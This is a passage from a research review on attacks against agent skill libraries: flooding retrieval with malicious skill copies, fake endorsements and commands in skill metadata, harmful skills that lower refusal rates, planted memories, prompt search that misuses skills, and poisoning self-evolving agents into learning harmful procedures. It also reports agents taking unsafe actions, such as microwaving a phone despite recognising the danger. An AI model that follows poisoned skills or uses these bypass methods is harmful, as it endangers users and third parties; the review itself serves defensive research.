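Suppose the five honest skills closest to a query score 0.72, 0.66, 0.64, 0.63 and 0.61, and a malicious skill scores 0.67. By itself, it takes second place and leaves four honest skills in the top five. If the attacker publishes 15 copies that score between 0.665 and 0.675, the copies take second to fifth place and leave only one honest skill.

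Security researchers call adding many copies of a malicious skill to a library a Sybil attack. When Badhe and Tiwari tested this with 15 copies, at least one malicious skill reached the top five for 93.20% of queries, and the average top-five list contained 2.84 malicious skills. A model choosing at random from those lists would pick a malicious skill 57% of the time.

Exact copies of a malicious skill would add malicious results without raising the share of queries affected, because a single copy would have appeared in the same result lists. Slightly different copies can match different queries. Badhe and Tiwari describe their copies as similar variants, so they probably affected more queries than exact copies would have.

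The small categories also made copies more likely to be retrieved. If the researchers added 15 copies to a category of about 22 honest skills, the copies made up about 40% of it. Five skills drawn at random from that category would include at least one copy 94% of the time, which is almost exactly the measured rate. But a random draw would contain only 2.0 copies on average, so the measured average of 2.84 does show that copies cluster together.

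In a large library, copies need to match users' requests. Jawad and Brunel added 200 fake tools to a library of 11,759 without aiming them at any particular task, and models chose one for at most 1% of requests. When the researchers instead wrote tools to match many likely requests, an average of 145 tools filled all five places for 91% of requests.

### Three filters before selection

Badhe and Tiwari's defence fetches 50 skills, filters them and passes the top five to the model. It has three parts:

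1. The duplicate filter drops a skill if its instructions are more than 85% similar to those of a skill already kept.
2. The behaviour filter drops a skill if its instructions use the network or start other programs and its description doesn't mention this.
3. The permission filter drops a skill if it requests sensitive permissions that its description doesn't justify.

The percentages in this table are the share of queries with at least one malicious skill in the top five:

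| Attack | Without filters | With filters | Average malicious skills per list, without and with filters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 copies | 93.20% | 26.59% | 2.84 / 0.27 |
| Semantic camouflage (harmful behaviour behind a relevant description) | 61.14% | 9.82% | 0.42 / 0.14 |
| Keyword stuffing | 46.59% | 7.83% | 0.38 / 0.12 |
| Trigger phrases aimed at particular queries | 31.82% | 17.50% | 0.50 / 0.17 |

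Two of the unfiltered averages for malicious skills per list are impossibly low. If 61.14% of lists contain at least one malicious skill, the average must be at least 0.61, but the paper gives 0.42. The average for keyword stuffing is given as 0.38 and should be at least 0.47. Badhe and Tiwari say they tested a simple version of each attack and one that a language model had improved, but they report only one row per attack, so the columns may come from different versions.

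The filtered rates for those two attacks are also doubtful, because neither matches a whole number of queries out of 440. For keyword stuffing, 34 queries would be 7.73% and 35 would be 7.95%. The filters may well have reduced both attacks, but by an uncertain amount. The results for copies and trigger phrases are consistent, apart from rounding.

Some copies survive because the duplicate filter keeps one skill from each group. After filtering, 26.59% of lists had a malicious skill and the average was 0.27 per list, so almost every affected list had exactly one. The attack was then about as effective as adding a single malicious skill to the category, which would reach a random list of five about 22% of the time.

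The duplicate filter can also keep a malicious copy of a skill and remove the original. This happens if the filter works down the ranking and the copy ranks above the original.

Trigger phrases can survive because they don't create a mismatch between a skill's description and its behaviour or permissions. Badhe and Tiwari give a similar explanation, but it doesn't explain why keyword stuffing, which needn't create a mismatch either, seems to have fallen much further. The skills in the two tests may have contained different harmful instructions, some of which were easier to detect. Results for each filter alone would help settle this, but the paper doesn't give them.

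The behaviour and permission filters check for concealment, so they can miss harm that a skill discloses. A malicious backup skill could pass both if its description disclosed that it uploads files to an outside server. Attackers can also optimize accurate descriptions to make agents more likely to select a skill. *MetaCascade*, whose method rewrites metadata without claiming new abilities, reports an average success rate of 74.24% without defences and 63.33% across four defences, including reranking and scanning.

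Badhe and Tiwari don't report how many harmless skills their filters removed. A filter that dropped every skill would score a perfect 0% on their main measure. The filters could remove many harmless skills, because *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* found defects in the routing text of most public skills.

The router in these tests was also weak by current standards. It used all-MiniLM-L6-v2, an embedding model with only 22 million parameters, and no reranker. A stronger router might resist keyword stuffing better, but it probably wouldn't stop an attacker who adds many entries written to match users' requests. Jawad and Brunel prepared 30 tools using the same small model and tested them on three other embedding models, where the tools filled the whole list of retrieved tools for 73% to 87% of requests.

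### Honest copies and disguised ones

Honest developers often copy skills. In *Latent Reuse in Agent Skills*, Zhu, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared 137,470 public skills and found that 66.8% had at least one close relative (an exact copy, a renamed copy or an adaptation). In 95.3% of the matching pairs, the two skills were published by different authors. Counting each group of relatives as one skill would reduce the collection to 56,043.

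A duplicate filter will therefore mostly remove harmless skills. This may not matter if the skill it keeps works equally well, but copies differ in quality. Among the skills that Zhu and colleagues grouped into families by name, 67% had a better version available.

Copy detection may be more useful after someone has identified a dangerous skill. Zhu and colleagues started with 938 skills that contained security-relevant code and looked for related skills. They found 6,376 more worth checking, of which 2,676 contained the same kind of code. Such code isn't necessarily malicious, but the method could help a registry find renamed copies of a skill it has already removed.

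Attackers can avoid duplicate filters by writing varied entries. In Jawad and Brunel's flooding attack, the model chose an attacker's tool for 84.8% of requests. Removing near-duplicates reduced this only to 83.6%, while a limit of two results per publisher reduced it to 41.4% and ensured that some legitimate tools always reached the list.

In that test, one account had published all the fake tools. The limit might have hindered past ClawHub campaigns, since two accounts published 81% of the malicious skills that Guo and colleagues collected. But an attacker with three accounts could again fill a list of five, so the limit must be combined with a measure that makes extra accounts hard to obtain.

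### Endorsements and commands

In the selection test, a model saw a request and five candidates, with their descriptions and declared permissions but not their instructions. A defence then rewrote the metadata to remove known prompt injections and unverified praise, and checked the claimed abilities and permissions. The table shows how often the model chose the malicious skill:

| What the attacker did | Without the defence | With the defence |
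| --- | --- | --- |
| Added a fake recommendation | 45.64% | 8.72% |
| Made a misleading claim, such as that the skill works only locally | 27.27% | 0.00% |
| Hid some of the required permissions | 11.36% | 5.68% |
| Used an ordinary description | 9.88% | 2.47% |
| Added a direct command to the model | 4.69% | 3.65% |

Compared with an ordinary description, fake recommendations, such as a claim to be an official skill, made the model more than four times as likely to choose the malicious skill. Direct commands seem to have made it less likely. Once the defence removed the fake recommendations, the model chose the malicious skill about as often as it did with an ordinary description and no defence, so the defence may have removed the whole advantage they gave.

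The paper doesn't give the sample sizes, but the smallest counts that match the percentages are a fall from 68 to 13 out of 149 for recommendations and from 9 to 7 out of 192 for commands. With samples of this size, the defence's effect on commands could easily be chance, but the gap between recommendations and commands is far too large to be chance.

A bigger problem is that the paper names Gemini 3.1 Pro in its description of the setup but Gemini 1.5 Flash, a much weaker model from 2024, in its account of the selection test. If Gemini 1.5 Flash is correct, the results are little evidence of how current models respond to either method.

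A better-controlled study also found that praise makes models more likely to choose a tool. Wang (2026), in *Advertising to Agents*, fixed the hypotheses and analysis in advance and had two small models, GPT-5.4-nano and GPT-5.4-mini, choose between pairs of tools, with each pair shown in both orders. Adding four kinds of praise together raised a tool's selection rate by 44 percentage points with nano and 43 with mini.

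Individual kinds of praise had smaller effects on their own. Claims of popularity added 18 points with nano and 16 with mini, while expert endorsements added 7 and 24. In three fields that Wang held back for a final check, combined praise still added more than 30 points, but no single kind had a statistically significant effect. The results are provisional because independent ratings of the phrases weren't finished.

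Praise never made either model choose a tool for the wrong region or language. But it raised the rate at which nano chose tools with too small a numeric limit, such as a file-size limit, from 16% to 51%. An attacker's copy of a popular skill may have no functional difference for the model to notice, so praise may affect the choice more.

Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?*, compared persuasion and commands more directly. They asked models to find the best of several similar options, such as research papers or products, then added either a false sign of prestige or a command to a worse option. This table shows how many percentage points the models' accuracy changed:

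| Model and task | False prestige | Command |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3 Pro, papers | −38.0 | −14.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, papers | −32.5 | −10.5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, products | −9.0 | +4.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, products | −10.0 | −46.0 |

Persuasion did more damage in three of these four cases, but a command was by far the most harmful to Gemini 2.5 Pro when it chose products. Small differences in these results mean little, because Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy with nothing added varied from 56.5% to 91.0% between tests on a third task, choosing job candidates.

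When Tang and colleagues made the best job candidate clearly better than the others, no manipulation changed GPT-4o's accuracy by more than half a point. The skills in SkillSec-Eval overlap heavily, so the fake recommendations probably had more influence than they would have had against a clearly better skill.

Many newer models resist familiar commands. *SkillLifeBench* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 89 tasks in which tool results contained hidden prompt injections published in 2024. Ten of the models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, never carried out the attacker's goal. DeepSeek-V3.2 did so in 35 tasks. Developers have had two years to train models against those attacks, so new attacks might work better.

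Badhe and Tiwari conclude that persuasive descriptions are the main weakness in skill selection. Their numbers support this for the model they tested, whose identity is unclear, but Tang and colleagues' product results show that it isn't true in general.

Persuasion may still be harder to defend against. Developers can train models to ignore orders in a skill's description, but an endorsement could be true and useful.

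A registry could verify endorsements itself, or keep publishers' praise out of the text that the model reads. Wang recommends the second and suggests listing a tool's limits in separate fields. With nano, this raised correct choices on tasks with numeric limits from 49% to 88%. A warning in the model's instructions was much less reliable and changed the behaviour of only one of five models in an earlier experiment.

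### The cost of checking submissions and updates

A registry can also try to stop malicious skills before the router ever searches them. Badhe and Tiwari compared fixed rules, which check things like signatures and altered files, with a language model that compares a skill's description, instructions and permissions:

| Admission check | Malicious skills admitted | Harmless skills rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
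| Fixed rules | 52.9% | 0.0% |
| Language model | 42.9% | 20.0% |
| Both | 7.9% | 20.0% |

The two checks catch different attacks, so only 7.9% of malicious skills passed both. If their misses were unrelated, about 23% would have passed. The benefit depends on the mix of attacks, however. Three of the six attack types involved missing signatures, altered files or old versions, and a registry with few such attacks would gain less from the rules.

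Rejecting a fifth of harmless skills is a serious drawback. In the earlier example of a registry with 10,000 skills, 1% of them malicious, the combined check would reduce malicious skills to about 0.1% of those admitted, but people would have to review more than 2,000 rejected skills to find the harmless ones.

Badhe and Tiwari's update check caught 92.5% of malicious updates but also rejected 37.0% of harmless ones, often because an honest developer had substantially changed a skill's instructions. Some rejected updates could be security fixes, and blocking those would leave users with the vulnerable version.

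### When the old version keeps running

An agent may keep running a skill's old code after a repair is approved, even though the registry lists the new version as active. This happens when a program saves a reference to the loaded code, called a handle, and the agent keeps using that handle after the update.

Zhang and colleagues reproduced this with a real OpenClaw update. The old version of a packaging skill included hidden version-control files in the archives it published, which could expose private information. The new version left them out. When the agent used a saved handle, it selected the new version but ran the old one, so the published archive still contained a hidden file. The archive also contained the requested document, so the task would have looked successful to the user.

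Across this and a second update, old code ran in 12 of 36 calls, and six of those calls caused harm. The rate was one-third because the experiment sent a third of the calls through saved handles. The result shows that the fault can occur, but not how often in ordinary use.

SkillLifeBench contains 388 cases in all, each pairing a normal version of a skill or tool response with an altered one. For 60 tasks based on these cases, the agent could inspect skills, choose between versions and reload them. The altered versions included replaced code, revoked permissions and outdated skills. These are the results for six of the 14 models:

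| Model | Completed normal tasks | Completed altered tasks without the attacker's goal | Attacker's goal reached |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.0% | 96.7% | 3.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.3% | 88.3% | 3.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88.3% | 56.7% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 85.0% | 51.7% | 43.3% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 33.3% | 31.7% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 38.3% | 10.0% | 8.3% |

A low score in the third column doesn't always mean an attack worked. GPT-6 Luna never carried out the attacker's goal, but it failed most of the normal tasks. The 60 tasks come from only 12 templates, so small differences between models aren't reliable.

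In the altered tasks, the models reached the attacker's goal 139 times, and in 103 of those runs they also completed the user's task. In 78 of the 139 runs, the harm first occurred after a call ran different code from the version the agent had selected. The filters between retrieval and selection can't catch this, because they check the listed skill rather than the code that later runs.

Zhang and colleagues also tested ways to recover from such faults, using two small Qwen models. When ordinary logs and version records guided the repair, 49.4% of later tasks succeeded without harm. Adding records of the code that actually ran raised this to 65.6%. A fixed rule that compared file fingerprints and checked saved handles did almost as well, at 64.9%. Restoring every approved skill and restarting the system reached 69.5% without any diagnosis.

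## Harmful requests with and without a skill in context

Most of the attacks described so far hurt a user who asked for something ordinary. A skill library can also help a user who wants to hurt someone else. For example, when a user asks for help with phishing, the retrieval step may load a ready-made phishing procedure into the model's context.

*HarmfulSkillBench* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, April 2026) measured how much having a skill in context changes a model's willingness to help with harmful requests. (This is a different team from the Jiang and colleagues who wrote the *SoK* survey.) On average, six models refused 91% of clearly prohibited tasks when given the task alone and 65% when it came with a matching skill.

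### Harmful skills on ClawHub and Skills.Rest

The team collected 98,440 skills from ClawHub and another registry, Skills.Rest, in March 2026. They counted a skill as harmful if its intended use breaks the usage policies of Anthropic and OpenAI, and they sorted the violations into two tiers:

- Tier 1 covers 14 kinds of prohibited use, such as cyberattacks, fraud and weapons development.
- Tier 2 covers seven sensitive fields, such as medical, legal and financial advice. The policies allow AI help here only if a qualified person reviews the result and the provider discloses that AI was involved. A Tier 2 skill counts as harmful if it lacks these safeguards.

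GPT-5.4-Mini scored each skill from 0 to 1 in every category, using only the skill's name, description and section headings. The researchers averaged the scores from three runs and labeled a skill harmful if its average was above 0.60 in any category. They labeled 4,858 skills harmful, or 4.9%. The share was 8.8% on ClawHub and 3.5% on Skills.Rest.

These shares aren't comparable with the earlier estimates for malicious skills, which attack their users. Some of the flagged skills are fairly respectable, such as a Tier 2 skill that estimates intensive-care patients' risk of death from published clinical scores. Tier 1 skills alone make up 3.2% of the total.

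The count is approximate. Two people checked 500 skills that had scored at least 0.50 and found that about a quarter of those above the threshold were harmless. They didn't check skills with lower scores, so nobody knows how many harmful ones the classifier missed there.

Jiang and colleagues also tried to find harmful skills by comparing embeddings of the skills and the policy categories. The best result from each of two embedding models was the same as flagging all 500 skills in the sample. This supports the earlier point that a similarity score is weak evidence of harm.

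Users do find these skills. On ClawHub, the median harmful skill had 261 downloads, compared with 229 for other skills.

### The same task with a skill and without one

The researchers built the benchmark from 200 skills, ten in each of 20 categories. They took 138 from the two registries and wrote the other 62, mostly for categories with few public skills, such as election interference. They paired each skill with one harmful task it would help with. GPT-5.4-Mini drafted the tasks, and the researchers selected and edited them.

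Each model faced three situations: the harmful task alone, the same task with the skill loaded, and the skill loaded with a request to plan its use but no stated harmful task. A scripted step loaded the skill, so neither a router nor the model chose it. GPT-5.4-Mini then judged whether each answer was a refusal and rated its harm from 1 to 5. For Tier 1, the harm score was:

harm score = (1 − refusal) × (rating − 1) ÷ 4

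The refusal variable is 1 if the model refused and 0 otherwise. A response scores 0 if the model refused and 1 if it gives a complete, ready-to-use harmful plan. For Tier 2, recommending expert review and disclosing the use of AI each remove half of the score.

Over all 200 skills, the average harm score was 0.27 for the task alone, 0.47 with the skill, and 0.76 with the skill and no stated task. Nearly all of this change came from Tier 1, where the models refused at these rates:

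| Model | Task alone | Task with skill | Skill, no stated task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 100.0% | 99.2% | 50.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 99.2% | 72.3% | 16.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 96.9% | 80.8% | 13.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.8% | 66.9% | 7.7% |
| GPT-4o | 83.8% | 26.2% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 73.8% | 44.6% | 0.0% |
| Average | 91.3% | 65.0% | 14.7% |
| Average harm score | 0.08 | 0.34 | 0.79 |

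The skill's effect varied widely between models. It cut GPT-4o's refusal rate by 58 percentage points, but GPT-5.4-Mini refused only one fewer of the 130 tasks. The GPT-5.4-Mini result calls for some caution because that model also wrote the tasks and judged the answers. Its refusal labels matched human reviewers' labels on 92% of a sample of 99 answers.

On Tier 2 tasks, the models refused less than 1% of the time in every situation. The average harm score still rose from 0.61 to 0.70 with the skill, partly because the share of answers recommending expert review fell from 29.8% to 15.7%.

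The effect of adding a skill also varied by subject. For cyberattacks, the average harm score rose from 0.08 to 0.65 when the skill was present. For surveillance and censorship, the average barely changed, from 0.21 to 0.20, and DeepSeek V3.2's score fell from 0.68 to 0.17. These numbers are rough because each category has only ten tasks, but they suggest that a skill can sometimes make a model more cautious. *Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025) examines a similar effect, in which harmful text in the context makes models refuse harmless questions.

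The experiment did not test a harmless skill, unrelated text of the same length, or the skill's text pasted into the user's message. Without these controls, it's hard to tell whether the skill's content, the longer context or the way the text was supplied lowered the refusal rate. The models also wrote plans instead of carrying them out, and all six date from early 2026 or earlier.

The results also depend on the skill always loading. If a router found a matching skill for only half of the Tier 1 tasks, the average refusal rate would be about 78%. A malicious user could bypass the router by installing the skill and asking for it by name.

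### When the user doesn't state the harmful purpose

Leaving out the harmful task had a larger effect than adding the skill. In 50.4% of the 780 combinations of model and Tier 1 skill, the model planned how to use the skill when the task was left out but refused when it was stated; the opposite happened once. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the models can recognise the harm, and that asking for a plan based on an installed skill "bypasses the refusal trigger".

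Some of the difference may also arise because the researchers wrote the tasks to be plainly harmful, while some of the skills have lawful uses. For example, a security tester could use a password-cracking skill on the systems of a company that hired them. A model might reasonably plan that work but refuse a request to break into someone else's account. So the two requests can differ both in how harmful they are and in how explicit the harm is.

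When the model didn't refuse, the judge rated its plans about 4.7 out of 5 for harmfulness on average. But the researchers had shown the judge the risk category they assigned to the skill, which may have raised its ratings.

### Ordinary skills under harmful requests

A skill might make a model more likely to help with a harmful request for at least three reasons. It supplies know-how, it can imply that somebody has authorized the work, and it surrounds the request with other text that makes the user's intent less prominent. A harmful skill can do all three at once, so HarmfulSkillBench can't separate their effects.

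In *Can Benign Skills Induce Misaligned Behavior in LLM Agents?*, Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026) gave agents harmful requests along with skills written for legitimate work. In one example, an agent without skills refused to microwave a phone. When given a skill with general instructions for household tasks, it put the phone in the microwave and turned it on, even though it had recognised the danger.

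The study covered five fairly small models and 316 pairs of related harmless and harmful requests from three benchmarks: SafeAgentBench (household tasks), AgentHarm (tasks using online services and other tools) and LPS-Bench (longer computer tasks). A retriever picked three skills for each request. The main measure was the share of harmful-request runs in which the agent took at least one unsafe action.

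Skills raised both accuracy on harmless requests and the unsafe-action rate by an average of 10.3 percentage points. The unsafe-action rate rose for every model on every benchmark. Expert-written skills, which were not learned from any agent's runs, raised it by 12.7 points.

The most useful comparison changes what the agent receives alongside a harmful request. These are averages over the five models and three benchmarks:

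| Text supplied with the request | Runs with an unsafe action |
| --- | --- |
| None | 43.1% |
| Neutral text as long as the matched skills | 39.1% |
| Randomly chosen ordinary skills | 43.4% |
| Ordinary skills matched to the request | 53.4% |

Extra text alone didn't raise the unsafe rate, which is evidence against dilution as the explanation. Random skills also made no difference on average, although they raised the rate by about 8 points on the household tasks. Perhaps household skills share enough steps that even a badly matched one is useful.

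For one model, Qwen3-30B, Zhang and colleagues also removed parts of the skills and tested a checker that reviews each proposed tool call before it runs. The table shows the unsafe-action rates:

| What the agent had | SafeAgentBench | AgentHarm | LPS-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No skill | 71.3% | 22.8% | 53.8% |
| Full skills | 86.7% | 30.7% | 66.2% |
| Skills without their steps | 67.3% | 16.8% | 58.5% |
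| Skills without their descriptions | 78.7% | 35.6% | 64.6% |
| Records of the original runs | 70.7% | 24.8% | 60.0% |
| Full skills, with the checker | 44.0% | 6.9% | 20.0% |

Without the steps, the average unsafe rate returned to roughly its level with no skill. Removing the descriptions had much less effect. This is good evidence that practical know-how affects the unsafe rate, at least for these agents.

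However, the same experience led to a lower unsafe rate as a record of earlier runs than as a finished skill. Converting a record into a skill makes the steps clearer and easier to reuse, but it also turns them into instructions. The experiment doesn't show which of these changes raised the unsafe rate.

The unsafe-action rate also depends on both willingness and ability, because an agent that tries to do something harmful but fails before taking an unsafe action counts as safe. Since the skills also made agents better at harmless tasks, some of the increase may come from agents that were already willing but less capable without the skills. Greater ability may also explain why 100 rounds of improving the skills on harmless tasks raised the unsafe rate by a further 4.9 points.

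Qwen3-30B took an unsafe action with skills in 50 of the 151 runs that had been safe without them. It failed to complete the harmful goal in 24 of those 50, so a study that counts only completed harmful tasks would miss those 24.

The checker judged each proposed action against the request and the steps so far, and ended the run if it found the action unsafe. This sharply reduced unsafe actions without removing the skills or requiring the agent's own model to refuse, but accuracy on harmless tasks fell by 2.7 to 7.7 points.

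### Memories that make a request look legitimate

An attacker can also give an agent a reason to help without giving it a procedure. Many personal agents store facts about their users and retrieve the ones closest to each new request. In *Beyond Similarity*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested cases in which a user first mentions an innocent-sounding job, hobby or project in ordinary conversation, then makes a harmful request on the same subject. For example, stored notes about wilderness survival might make a later question about starting an uncontrolled fire seem harmless.

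The researchers ran this attack on six models, using three memory systems and OpenClaw. According to the paper's text, the average success rate rose from 3.9% without memory to between 18.2% and 24.6% with it. The paper's results table gives slightly different averages, 3.1% without memory and 19.4% to 23.1% with it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never gave harmful help without memory but did so for 17.5% to 22.0% of requests with it.

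*Beyond Similarity* distinguishes a memory's similarity to a request from its admissibility, meaning whether the memory should influence the answer. Retrieval fails when an inadmissible memory ranks in the top k. In OpenClaw with GPT-4o-mini, a small filter between the memory search and the model cut the attack success rate from 16.8% to 4.4%.

The benchmark comes from *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks* (2026), which tested whether the amount of memory matters or only its subject. Adding memories raised the success rate mainly for harmful requests on the same theme as the memories. For other requests, the rate stayed about the same or fell.

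These memories describe a person's background rather than how to do anything, so the results support implied authorization. Like the results with neutral text, they also count against dilution. But both experiments used limited amounts of text, and the results might differ with a very long context.

HarmfulSkillBench offers weaker evidence on the same question. When models didn't refuse a Tier 1 task, their average harm score was about 0.9 without the skill and 0.97 with it, so most of the overall increase in harm came from fewer refusals. If the skill mainly supplied know-how, the scores for these answers should have risen more. But a score of 0.9 leaves little room for an increase, and a model might also refuse less readily when it only needs to repeat instructions it has just read.

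Either know-how or implied authorization therefore seems able to raise the risk on its own, and neither needs much dilution to work. No experiment here separates the two inside a harmful skill. Researchers could do so by removing a skill's steps but keeping its claims of a legitimate purpose, then doing the reverse, and comparing refusal rates.

Earlier work on document search found a similar effect. In *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025), Llama-3-8B gave unsafe answers 0.3% of the time without retrieval and 7.9% with safe documents. In one case, a model used a document about countering climate change denial to write a speech promoting denial. Llama-3-8B is now old. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) sets out to test whether retrieval reduces safety only when the documents are unsafe.

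### Searching for a prompt that misuses a skill

Duan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *SkillAttack*, left the skills unchanged and varied only the user's prompt. Their system looks for up to five weaknesses in a skill and writes a prompt aimed at each. It then watches what the agent does and revises the prompts for up to five rounds. They compared this with one openly malicious request per skill:

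| Skills tested | Single request, range across ten models | SkillAttack, range across ten models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 30 with openly malicious instructions | 3–13% | 73–93% |
| 41 with instructions that might be legitimate | 0–12% | 56–88% |
| 100 popular ClawHub skills | 1–4% | 9–26% |

The first two groups come from Schmotz and colleagues' benchmark, so those skills already contained harmful instructions. The ClawHub skills are a better test of whether prompts alone can misuse ordinary skills. The average success rate with the ClawHub skills was 16.4%, compared with 2.0% for the single request.

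Much of that difference probably comes from the number of attempts, since SkillAttack had up to 25 per skill. Only 10.8% of its successes on ClawHub skills came in the first round. That is about 1.8% of the skills, almost the same as the rate for the single request. The study doesn't test 25 different direct requests, so it's unclear how much the feedback helps.

The test for success is also generous because it counts attempts. In the paper's worked example, the agent succeeded by trying to open one of the skill's scripts, where the developer had left an access key. The skill was on a public registry, so the attacker could have read the key there without an agent.

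This attack makes the most sense when the user doesn't own the agent, as with a company's public support bot. The victim may then be the company or its other customers. An owner who attacks a private agent mostly risks their own files, unless the agent can reach other people's systems.

### How retrieval attacks differ from jailbreaks

A retrieval attack first has to raise the poisoned skill's relevance score. It can therefore fail because another skill is a better match, even if the model would have obeyed every instruction in the poisoned one. A jailbreak doesn't have to compete with other skills because it targets the model's trained refusal.

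| Attack | What the attacker controls | Usual victim | How long it can last |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jailbreak of a direct answer | The user's request | Other people | One conversation, unless someone repeats it |
| Poisoned skill with a high rank | A skill in the library | The user | Until someone removes the skill from every place that holds it |
| Harmful skill used on purpose | The request and often the choice of skill | Other people | While the skill remains available |
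| Planted memory | Earlier conversations and the request | Other people | Across one user's sessions |
| Prompt that misuses an ordinary skill | The user's request | The agent's owner or other people | One conversation, though the weakness remains |

Only the poisoned-skill attack requires the attacker to manipulate a skill's rank. The planted-memory attack is similar because the user influences what the memory search finds, but the same user also writes the harmful request.

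Persistence matters most for published skills. One upload can affect many people who have never contacted the attacker, while a jailbreak affects only conversations in which somebody uses it. People share jailbreaks too. Developers can train models to resist known jailbreaks, but that training doesn't lower a poisoned skill's rank in retrieval results. An agent that writes a harmful skill into its own library also creates a lasting risk.

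Retrieval bypasses safety training when it ranks skills by embedding score, because ranking has no step at which the model can refuse. This is much less true once the model starts reading, because it can still decline to select the skill, refuse after reading it, or stop before acting. HarmfulSkillBench gave models no chance to decline selection, and they still refused 65% of the Tier 1 tasks that came with a skill.

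Refusals are much rarer when the user's request contains nothing harmful. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (Yang et al., 2026) reports that poisoned skill files led Gemini CLI to attempt harmful commands in about 96% of runs and Qwen Code in 72% to 74%. Only 1.99% of all runs ended in an explicit safety refusal. Attacks usually failed because the agent overlooked the harmful step or mentioned it without committing to run it.

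As in the HarmfulSkillBench runs with no stated task, only the skill reveals the harm, and most models proceed. One likely reason, which *SkillHarm* also gives, is that agents load skills to follow them. Jiang and colleagues recommend training models to apply the same standards to a skill's text as to a user's request.

A higher refusal rate doesn't necessarily mean proportionally less harm. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) reports refusal rates of 23.6% and 23.7% for two types of role-play jailbreak prompt, but models gave harmful help in 50.5% of cases with one type and 65.8% with the other, because an answer that isn't a refusal can still be useless to an attacker.

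## Agents that write harmful skills into their own libraries

Most unsafe skills described so far came from outside publishers, but a self-evolving agent can write one itself if an attacker manipulates the interactions it learns from.

### How an agent learns a skill

Voyager, the Minecraft agent, retrieves its tested programs by comparing a new task with their descriptions. ExpeL reviews its successes and failures on past tasks and writes general lessons for later tasks. AutoSkill builds skills from a user's conversations, revises them as more conversations arrive, and retrieves the relevant ones for each request.

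All of these systems learn from what seems to have worked. Voyager's check can show that a program completed its task, but not that the task was harmless. Conversations provide even less evidence, because the user's apparent satisfaction may be the only sign that an answer was good.

The attacker therefore has to get the agent to learn the skill before anything can retrieve it. If retrieval and selection count as one step, the earlier formula becomes:

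P(harm) = P(learned) × P(retrieved, given learned) × P(carried out, given retrieved)

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *When Experience Becomes Instruction*, break the learning step into three parts. The manipulated record must enter the batch that the agent learns from, the agent must treat the behaviour as a reusable lesson instead of an accident, and the lesson must remain in the skill that the agent writes. A poisoned document in a database skips the last two parts, because a retriever returns it unchanged.

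Who is at risk depends on whose experience the agent learns from. AutoSkill keeps separate skills for each user, so someone who plants a harmful skill mostly affects their own agent, unless they have broken into another person's account. SkillClaw, another self-evolving system, pools sessions from many users and sends the updated skills to all of them, so one user can affect the rest.

### Planting a harmful procedure

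*EvoSkill Injection* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, August 2026) tested whether AutoSkill, Voyager and ExpeL would learn harmful procedures from fake successes. The researchers had a language model write 800 conversations, 100 in each of eight categories such as cybercrime, physical harm and privacy violations. In each conversation, a user asks for something harmful, the assistant appears to provide it, and the user treats the result as a success worth repeating. The researchers gave the agents these conversations as ordinary history and let them draw their own lessons.

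The attacker in this test writes both the user's and the assistant's sides of the conversation. A person typing into an ordinary chat window can't do that, though someone who can import chat histories might be able to. The study therefore measures what an agent learns from a fake success, not how hard it would be to get the harmful answer from the model.

The attack has up to three stages. The attacker tries to make the agent create a harmful skill (generation), replace it with a more harmful version (escalation), and treat the harmful behaviour as standard (reinforcement). After each attempt, a judge model opened a new session and asked a related question. The attempt succeeded only if the agent retrieved a stored skill and gave a harmful answer that reflected it, so these rates cover all three terms in the formula.

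The researchers allowed four attempts per stage and revised the conversation after each failure. These are the results for AutoSkill running GPT-4o-mini:

| Stages in the attack | Stage measured | Success after one attempt | Success after four attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Generation only | Generation | 18.8% | 51.6% |
| Generation and escalation | Generation | 20.9% | 52.0% |
| Generation and escalation | Escalation | 25.6% | 57.5% |
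| All three | Generation | 32.1% | 43.5% |
| All three | Escalation | 48.5% | 54.6% |
| All three | Reinforcement | 42.0% | 49.9% |

The paper's introduction summarises the results as 43.5%, 54.6% and 49.9%. These are the four-attempt results for each stage of the full, three-stage attack, not averages or the results of three separate attacks. Generation did better when the researchers ran it alone, at 51.6%.

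Much of the rise from 18.8% to 51.6% could come from repetition. Four independent attempts with an 18.8% chance each would succeed at least once 56.5% of the time (1 − 0.812⁴). The revisions may still have helped, since the cases that fail on the first attempt are probably the harder ones.

Escalation can succeed more often than generation because an escalation conversation sometimes creates a harmful skill where generation had failed. Generation succeeded on the first attempt 18.8% and 20.9% of the time in two of the attacks but 32.1% in the third, although this stage is supposed to be the same in all three. With 800 cases, that gap is too large to be chance, so the setups probably differed in some way that the paper doesn't describe.

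Success rates varied widely by model. When GPT-4o-mini ran the attack, generation succeeded after four attempts in 70.9% of cases against Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 12.4% against DeepSeek-V4-Pro. When DeepSeek-V4-Pro attacked an agent running the same model, the rate was 79.4%. A stronger attacker probably helps, but the judge also ran on the attacker's model, so a more lenient judge could account for part of the increase. When GPT-5.4 was both attacker and target, the rate was 19.9%.

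### Innocent-looking requests that match the stored skill

A stored skill is more dangerous if it can affect requests that don't look harmful. Kim and colleagues built a second benchmark, EvoSkillSafetyBench, to test this. They compared the original harmful requests with the agent's stored skills, favoured the requests that shared the most words with those skills, and rewrote them without the dangerous terms or the stated harmful purpose. The rewritten requests still resembled the skills closely enough for the agent's search to find those skills.

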